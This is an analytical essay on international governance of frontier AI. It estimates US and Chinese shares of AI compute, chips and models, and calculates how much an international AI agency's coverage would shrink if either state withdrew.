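# Concentration of frontier AI capacity and what one leading state's exit would cost an international AI agency

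## What an international AI agency would do, and the argument about one state leaving

An international AI agency is a proposed treaty body that would monitor the most capable AI systems, set standards for them, or limit how developers train them. Academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General have suggested versions of it since 2023. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

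One worry about an international AI agency is that it would lose most of what it exists to govern if the United States or China left. Most of the chips, data centres and companies behind the most capable systems are in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. A health or culture body, by contrast, mainly loses money and expertise when a state leaves.

### Frontier AI and compute

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available.

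Developers train such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers slightly after each batch. *Compute* is the computing power of the specialised chips that do this arithmetic. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip.

A single chip is far too slow to train a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An H100 chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so one chip would need more than 600 years. Finishing in three months would take roughly 2,500 chips at full speed, and more in practice, because no cluster runs at its peak. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly over very fast links, which is why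 developers pack them into a few large sites.

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, projected that a single training run in 2030 could be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, the demand of a city of a million people. Few organisations could pay for that and none could easily hide it. Belfield concluded that a regulator of frontier training would have to deal with only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Chip production is even more concentrated. Many steps have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

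All this assumes that progress keeps depending on ever more compute, as Belfield acknowledged. Much better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for governing AI through its hardware. As long as the assumption holds, a country's *frontier AI capacity* is the compute, chip supply and companies it needs to train and run frontier AI.

### The tasks

Ho and colleagues identified eight functions that international bodies could perform and grouped them into four institutional models: a scientific commission, an organisation for standards and monitoring, a collaborative that would build or distribute advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Other writers divide the work differently, and some add further functions.

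Research assessment requires the least from governments. Scientists review the evidence on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The UN General Assembly has already created a body for this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, according to UN India. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

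An agency could also write standards, for instance on how to test a model before release or protect it from theft, and help national regulators apply them. Ho and colleagues used the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model for enforcing such standards. States can close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification, and they could refuse AI imports on similar grounds.

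Inspection is more intrusive, but how much more depends on its form. A state may report on itself, as under the Paris climate agreement. It may also let outsiders review its laws and how it enforces them or, most intrusively, let inspectors enter large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder with each step. Belfield described some techniques that might reduce objections. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing. Inspectors on site would then only need to check a sample of racks for tampering.

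Limits on training regulate AI development directly. In Belfield's scheme, a developer planning a training run above a set threshold (10²⁶ operations when Belfield wrote) would at first only have to notify its government. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to wait for approval, as rocket launch operators do. National regulators would hold these powers, and the agency would harmonise their rules and check compliance. Some campaigners want to go further. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to halt the most dangerous lines of development, in particular AI that improves itself.

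Emergency response is the least developed of the tasks, and Ho and colleagues did not list it separately among their eight functions. It would include prompt disclosure of serious incidents and near misses, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for at a summit in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would also include a way to cut off a system. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the same summit that her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She meant a national power written into the terms of sale.

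An agency could also share the benefits of AI. Participants at that summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of compute. Such benefits can also give states a reason to take part, and Ho and colleagues suggested that access to advanced models or computing resources might depend on participation.

### An IAEA for AI

Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and access. This combination of control and help comes from the IAEA's statute, which commits that agency to spreading the benefits of atomic energy while preventing its assistance from being used for military purposes. Belfield's agency would likewise encourage frontier AI development and try to make it safe. It would monitor individual firms and their clusters of chips, whereas a rival 2023 design by Robert Trager and others would certify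 whole jurisdictions, modeled on ICAO's approach.

Belfield lists three main objections that critics make to the nuclear analogy: governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear technology in 1957, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. Belfield's reply to the software objection is the most convincing. Someone can copy a finished model, but training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of power, and inspectors can find both. The reply about agreement relies on tests of future models to provide evidence that governments will accept, which in 2024 was largely a hope.

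Even the IAEA, the precedent for such an agency, was founded in 1957 and took some thirteen years to produce its model agreement on inspections. Belfield thought that including every state with frontier developers would reduce the temptation to undercut one another on safety. But US-China antagonism, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage made an agency of US allies, without China, more likely.

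### One central body or several

An older question is whether AI needs a single central body at all. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for an answer in the history of other treaties.

They found that a central body gains power over states and other institutions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so powerful that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. For years, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A single forum also costs less to attend, which matters most to poor states and civil society groups.

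One risk of a central body is delay. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while in the round of talks that opened in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI negotiations to be especially slow, because talks take longer when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest. A central body is also brittle, because lobbyists have only one institution to capture and its failure would affect every issue it handles.

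An international AI agency also faces a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Cihon and colleagues give the Paris Agreement as an example. Negotiators left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but American membership "proved temporary" anyway. Powerful states can also escape an agency's rules by moving an issue to a forum they prefer. The United States led most of the successful cases that Cihon and colleagues cite.

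They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that a bad one, once in place, might be worse than a patchwork. They also acknowledged that the real obstacle might be geopolitical, in which case no choice of structure would remove it. They noted that the states leading in AI might be the most averse to global rules.

### Where things stood in late 2026

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI as the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads. That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that Trump also hosted American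 technology executives that month and that they agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety.

No AI agency has both the United States and China as members. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the United States has not joined, and the two governments have a separate dialogue on AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but GDN Online noted that it was meant for discussion, not for producing a treaty. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

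On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build these systems must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

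Such a framework could lead to an agency, though Guterres did not explicitly ask for one. He was due to leave office at the end of December, and in late November governments had not yet chosen a successor. One candidate had already called for regulating AI along the lines of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The AFP news agency's report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

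### The argument in five premises

Suppose governments nevertheless set up an agency and both *leading states*, the United States and China, joined. *Exit* means a member's formal withdrawal, which excludes never joining and staying in while breaking the rules. The agency's *governed activity* is whatever its rules are meant to regulate, such as large training runs or the operation of large data centres. Its *coverage* is the share of the world's governed activity that falls under its members. The argument runs as follows.

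1. Frontier AI capacity sits mainly in two states, and most of it in one, the United States.
2. That capacity is what an AI agency governs.
3. Exit takes the capacity out of the agency's reach, because a treaty gives inspectors no right of entry to a state that has left it.
4. Exits from health and culture bodies do not do this. The body loses funds and expertise, but most of the patients or heritage sites it looks after are in other countries.
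5. Other states cannot make up the loss, neither those with large amounts of compute of their own nor those whose firms control a step in chip production.

If every state is a member at the start and a state with a share *s* of the world's governed activity leaves, coverage falls from 1 to 1 − *s*. It falls further if developers elsewhere then move their work to that state, which is called *leakage*. If the fifth premise is right, coverage does not recover.

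No author named above has made the whole argument, but several have made parts of it. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, as allAfrica reported, and in 2020 Cihon and colleagues had already described the supply of computing power as highly concentrated. Belfield makes the fullest case that an agency's real target is the hardware and the few companies that run it.

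Ho and colleagues come closest to the third premise. They held that an agency's impact depends on states adopting its standards or accepting its monitoring, and that it may be especially important for governance to cover the countries whose firms are at the frontier. But they were writing about how to get states to join, so applying their argument to a state's exit is an inference. No one in this group clearly makes the comparison with health and culture bodies.

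Belfield's proposal supports the opposite conclusion on the fifth premise. Under a companion treaty to the agency, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards. Chips go out of date so quickly that a state could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield says companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States make such a cut-off possible. The plan therefore counts the United States among the enforcers, and Belfield does not work out what the other four could do if the United States left.

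## Where frontier AI capacity sits, by several measures

Counts of computing power support the first premise, that two states, above all the United States, hold most frontier AI capacity. The premise is weaker for models, because the best Chinese ones are only some months behind the best American ones, and it is false for chip fabrication, most of which is done in Taiwan.

A country's share also depends on whether one counts what its companies own or what is located on its territory. According to Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither ownership nor location is enough to give a government control. Both would matter to an AI agency, since its inspectors would need to enter a building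 in one country and its rules might have to bind a company based in another.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, published the most direct estimate in October 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

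The estimate relies on customs records, to which Epoch AI adds an estimate of domestic production. Almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one device, so trade data can show where it goes next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives further figures from the same work. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. It does so partly because American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced chips since 2022. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent.

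Customs records show where a server went but not who uses it, and the importing and exporting countries' records sometimes differ. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Anyone relying on the Malaysian figure would place about $3 billion of hardware in the wrong country.

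An older method adds up the performance of individual chip clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75 per cent of the total performance in its dataset and China at 15 per cent. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025 and adds that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

Cluster data are incomplete, especially for China, whose computing infrastructure is opaque. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, but China's share could still be higher or lower than 15 per cent, because the dataset very probably misses American clusters as well. The figure is also old, and most of the compute sold since then has gone to the United States.

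The largest sites are overwhelmingly American. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 very large AI data centres, three of them in China, were running or under construction in July 2026, with about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, point out that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic.

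### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, a share that had been falling.

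Epoch AI bases these figures on the revenue that chip sellers report. It uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among buyers, then converts each type into H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI models often use. Peak speed overstates some chips' practical performance, and sellers may record a sale months before the chip is running in a data centre. The data don't identify the buyers of a sizeable minority of chips.

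The five companies' 71 per cent share of the world's compute is close to the 72 per cent located in the United States only by coincidence. The first figure includes the companies' data centres abroad, and the second includes chips that other American firms own at home. One of those other firms, the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had roughly 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so American companies must have owned at least 74 per cent.

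Counting compute by location and by owner could give increasingly different national totals. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies, according to Epoch AI's list of planned clusters. All of that compute would count as Emirati by location, but American companies might own much of it.

### Why the Chinese figures differ

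| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location (customs records) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Compute by location (known clusters) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

Smuggling could account for most of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent. The ownership data leave out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. China had acquired about 1.2 million more through legal imports and its own production. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings China's total to roughly 1.9 million, or 9 per cent of a world total of about 20 million. The bottom of the range would give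 China 7 per cent and the top 14 per cent.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that left the legal supply chain, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI then scaled the total up for undiscovered cases and down for allegations that may be false. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

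These estimates agree reasonably closely, but they depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed a rate between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates offer less support than they seem to because they share a source. The dealer figures draw on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the same estimate to reach a total of 452,000.

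Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, give a more recent and higher figure, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the smuggled chips would amount to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch AI's range, although the newer count may run to a later date than Epoch AI's. These quantities are still small by American standards. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equated 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers of early 2026.

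Chinese companies can also rent compute in other countries, which American rules generally allow. The ownership data count those chips under the cloud company and the location data count them under the host country, so both understate China's compute use, though it is unclear by how much.

China's measured share also depends on the unit, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share of owned compute at about 11 per cent in gigawatts and about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents.

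None of these corrections changes the ranking. Even if smuggling was at the top of the range, the United States has about five times as much compute as China.

### Who uses the compute, and who makes the best models

Much of the world's AI compute is used for things other than frontier AI. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the working total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier divisions of Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they share their parent companies' chips with advertising, recommendation systems and, at Google, outside cloud customers. If each division used half of its parent's compute, which is a rough guess, the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably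 goes to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies, image and video generation, biology, robotics and other uses.

Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. They depend partly on how long chips take to install. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. A longer delay would mean a larger share for the frontier developers.

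That share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled theirs each year and the world's kept tripling, their joint share would double in about two and a half years, though chip production may not allow such growth.

All five developers are American. Epoch AI has published regular estimates of their compute since September 2026. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists no Chinese developer, so the data on users do not include a national share for China.

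Evidence on where training takes place is thinner. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. But its chart assigns each model to the countries associated with it, which may not include the country where it was trained. The chart also relies on estimates of training compute, which have been scarce for closed frontier models since early 2025. The known sites do point to the United States. Much of Anthropic's compute is at the Indiana campus, and xAI's main data centres are in Memphis.

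In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The gap in revenue is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

China's lag of some months is surprisingly short given that it has perhaps a seventh of America's compute. Compute limits how many large models a country can train and how many users it can serve, but it seems to limit the quality of the country's best model less. China therefore matters more to an AI agency than its share of compute suggests, at least if the agency is mainly concerned with what the most capable models can do.

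### Who designs and fabricates the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Huawei is the only non-American company among them, and its output is small. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei will make less than half of that in all of 2026.

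Chinese developers still prefer American hardware when they can get it. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, one of the best known, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Chip fabrication is distributed very differently. According to Epoch AI, Taiwan's TSMC makes and packages the most advanced processors for the leading chip designers. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor. Two of its main producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. Even Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from the two Korean firms. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

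The United States designs AI chips and hosts most of them, but it depends on Taiwan to make them, so the first premise is wrong about the supply of new chips. That dependence might give other states some leverage over a country that left the agency.

### Whether the concentration will last

National shares can change quickly because the stock of chips grows so fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips from the past two years make up more than four-fifths of all the compute ever sold. If new chips started going to other countries, national shares would change greatly within two or three years. So far, they have shifted towards the United States, whose share of new compute in early 2026 was six percentage points above its share since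 2022.

China is far from making enough of its own chips to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The immediate bottleneck is memory. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total use a slower type, and most of the others use the last of the foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case in which China increases its production of this memory 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei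 would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

This may understate China's capacity somewhat. China has other chip designers besides Huawei, and Epoch AI assumed that a third of the memory from China's main producer would go to them by 2028. Peak arithmetic speed is also only one measure of capacity. Measured by how fast the chips can move data in and out of memory, which matters a great deal for running models, Huawei's output rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. But weaker software lowers China's effective capacity, and the gap is too large for any of these factors to close before 2030. After that, the outlook is less certain because China may have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which export controls now keep out of the country.

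*Europe 2031* forecasts that in 2031 the United States will have just under 70 per cent of the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, China about 15, Europe slightly over 5 and the rest of the world about 11. Total capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370. Growth would slow sharply towards the end because the world can't build advanced lithography machines fast enough.

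The American figure is what is left after subtracting the others, so any errors in them affect it too. The European figure comes from a list of data centres that companies and governments have announced, and assumes that they will build most of them. The figure for the rest of the world is less certain. The largest announced projects, in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, add up to almost 24 gigawatts, but 11 per cent of 370 gigawatts is about 41. Much of the difference would have to come from smaller or unannounced projects. If these are not built, the American share will be higher.

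The Chinese figure follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it fits badly with Epoch AI's findings on Huawei. China's main chip designer, Huawei, produces around 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, so China's share will fall unless it can import or smuggle chips on a large scale. The mismatch is partly because the figure measures electrical power rather than compute. If the gap in energy efficiency between Chinese and American chips is the same in 2031 as it is today, 15 per cent of the gigawatts would be only about 7 per cent of the H100-equivalents, and the American share would be about three-quarters.

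In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States' share of global computing power would rise to about 80 per cent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). As a member of the government, he has an incentive to say so, but the figure is plausible because 78 per cent of new compute was already going to the United States.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the American lead fragile. They modelled the returns on a data centre in different countries and found that how soon it can start running matters most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime and drop the United States from first to fifth in their ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Crowded power grids, slow permits and local opposition make delays quite possible. But the ranking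 measures how attractive a country is to investors, and the four countries that would overtake the United States start from a much smaller base. If American companies built in the Gulf instead, America's share by location would fall, but its share by ownership might not.

Government policy could change the numbers faster than any of this. McGuire reported in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there. By December 2026 the direction of policy was less clear. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers both a deal with China and much stricter enforcement, and expects something in between.

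CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the build-out, so each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be equal to 2.3 million H100s, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. Sales would also depend on China's willingness to accept the chips. When Washington lifted its restrictions on an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, in July 2025, China restricted the imports itself.

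## How much governed activity would leave with one state

An American exit would put about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute out of an agency's reach, compared with about 10 per cent for a Chinese exit. By this measure, the United States is the only state whose exit would remove most of what the agency governs. These shares would change if the agency regulated something other than compute, or if its rules followed companies instead of territory.

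### The calculation

If *sᵢ* is state *i*'s share of the world's governed activity, coverage is

*C* = Σ *sᵢ*, added up over all members.

If the agency governs the operation of AI chips, and each chip counts towards the country where it runs, Epoch AI's customs-based estimates give the United States 72 per cent of the governed activity, China 10 per cent and all other states 18 per cent. An agency that began with every state as a member would therefore cover 28 per cent of the activity if the United States left, 90 per cent if China left, and 18 per cent if both left. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the two countries' joint share of frontier computing power at about 90 per cent, which would leave the agency with about 10 per cent if both left.

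How much the agency would lose therefore depends on which leading state leaves. It would still reach nine-tenths of the world's compute without China, but little more than a quarter without the United States.

Assuming universal membership is generous, because a smaller agency could depend even more on one member. When a state leaves, the proportion of coverage lost is that state's share divided by the agency's coverage before the exit. An agency of every state except China would start with 90 per cent coverage and fall to 18 per cent if the United States left, a loss of four-fifths. A Chinese exit could do similar damage only if the United States were already outside.

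Coverage measures only the activity the rules formally apply to. A member can break them, and a company in a state that has left can keep following them voluntarily. The calculation also treats all AI chips alike, although the five leading American developers together probably use less than half of them. The 28 per cent still covered after an American exit could therefore include very little frontier training.

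### Other things an agency might govern

An agency could regulate training runs, data centres or the sale of models. The table repeats the calculation for the nearest available measure of each, again assuming that every state starts as a member.

| What the agency governs | US share | China's share | Left after a US exit | Left after a Chinese exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by location | 72% | 10% | 28% | 90% |
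| AI compute, by owner | At least 74% | 5–9% | At most 26% | 91–95% |
| All data centres, by number | 45% | No figure | 55% | No figure |
| Models in use (revenue of eight firms) | 91% | 9% | 9% | 91% |
| Record-setting reasoning models, 2024–25 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Training runs are the hardest activity to divide by country. There seems to be no published count, by country, of runs above a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, so the last row uses capability records as a rough substitute. Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the first five to set a record on the index, starting in September 2024, all came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If only models like these passed the agency's threshold, an American exit would leave it with nothing to govern.

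A lower threshold would bring in more Chinese runs. If 20 runs a year passed it, 16 of them American and four Chinese, an American exit would leave 20 per cent of them under the agency. The agency can therefore reduce its dependence on the United States somewhat, but only by regulating less advanced models as well.

The data-centre row looks much less concentrated because it is a count of buildings. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites the trade insurer Allianz Trade's figure of 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45 per cent of the world total, which implies about 6,600 elsewhere. But the count includes ordinary data centres that host websites and company records, most of which an AI agency would have little reason to inspect. Sites with large numbers of AI chips are far more concentrated in the United States.

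For models in use, the table relies on revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so if those eight firms were the whole market, the American share would be 91 per cent. Including Google and the other American sellers would raise that share. Revenue leaves out people who run free Chinese models on their own machines, and counting them would lower the American share, possibly by a lot.

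Revenue also shows where the seller is based, not where the customers are. An agency that regulated which models people may use in its members' markets would still cover most of the world's users after an American exit.

### Rules that follow territory and rules that follow companies

A treaty can assign a data centre to the state where the building stands (territory) or the state where its owner has its headquarters (nationality). The United States' share is currently nearly the same under both rules, at 72 per cent by territory and at least 74 per cent by nationality, though the rules would assign some individual sites to different states.

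An agency could also combine the rules and claim a site whenever the host or the owner's home state is a member. Liu and Turobov similarly record a country as taking part in a step of the AI supply chain if a supplier has its headquarters there or the work takes place there, and they count the country once if both are true. If the United States left, the agency would lose only the sites that are both located there and American-owned.

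How much that would save depends on the share of the world's compute that American companies own inside the United States, which nobody has published. Suppose it is 65 per cent. Another 7 per cent would then belong to foreign owners in the United States, and 9 per cent to American owners abroad. The agency would keep 35 per cent of the world's compute. If its rules instead applied only where both the owner's and the host country's governments were members, it would lose all three groups and keep 19 per cent.

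Given the two totals, the overlap could be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. The agency would keep 28 to 54 per cent under the broader rule and 0 to 26 per cent under the stricter one. These ranges are rough because the location and ownership figures come from different methods and cover different periods. The overlap is probably near the top of its range, because the big American cloud companies have built so much at home. If so, the broader rule would add only a few percentage points to what the agency keeps.

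According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. If a French company trained a model on American-owned chips in Norway, the run would be Norwegian by territory, American by chip ownership and French by developer nationality. After an American exit, the agency would lose the run only if it assigned runs to states by chip ownership.

Each rule also gives the agency a different kind of power. Territory matters most for inspection. If the same French company trained its model in Texas, France could require it to report the run and wait for approval, but inspectors could not enter the building without American consent. The third premise, that exit takes frontier AI capacity out of the agency's reach, is therefore strictly true of on-site inspection. It is less true of duties that members place on their own developers, though members could bind few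 frontier developers this way. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

A rule based on nationality can have wide effects. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

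That was an export control, not an agency's rule, but it bears on both ways of counting. Sorting users by nationality proved impractical at short notice, and a government could stop its company from serving customers in other countries, whatever those countries' laws said. After an American exit, an agency that counted by territory would still list American-owned data centres in Europe as covered, even though Washington would keep its power over their owners. This leaves open whether the host governments could enforce the agency's rules there.

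### Leakage

The analysis so far assumes that all chips and developers stay where they are. Some might move, because complying with an agency's rules takes time and money, and a state that has left can offer to host the same work without those rules.

After an American exit, China's 10 per cent would be unlikely to move to the United States, given export controls and the rivalry between the two governments, but the 18 per cent in other states could. If a fraction *λ* of that 18 per cent moves, the agency's coverage falls to 28 − 18*λ* per cent. Coverage would be 23.5 per cent if a quarter moves, 19 per cent if half does, and only China's 10 per cent if all of it does.

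A developer in a member state can move its training to the United States without shipping any hardware, by renting chips there. American rules generally let even Chinese companies rent compute abroad, as Epoch AI notes, so a European or Japanese company would probably face few obstacles. A rule based on the developer's nationality would still apply to the rented chips, so it would limit this leakage better than a territorial rule. The developer could respond by moving its headquarters, but that is a much bigger step than renting chips.

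Leakage could happen faster through new construction than through relocation, because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute when the United States leaves, 28 of them in the remaining members, and the total triples every year, as it did in 2025. In early 2026, 22 per cent of new compute went to countries other than the United States. If that continued, the members would have 72 of 300 units (24 per cent) after one year and 204 of 900 (23 per cent) after two. Their share would fall this much even without leakage, because most new chips already go to the United States.

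If the exit halved the members' share of new compute to 11 per cent, they would have 50 of 300 units after one year (17 per cent) and 116 of 900 after two (13 per cent). Coverage would fall by more than half in two years even if no existing chips left member states.

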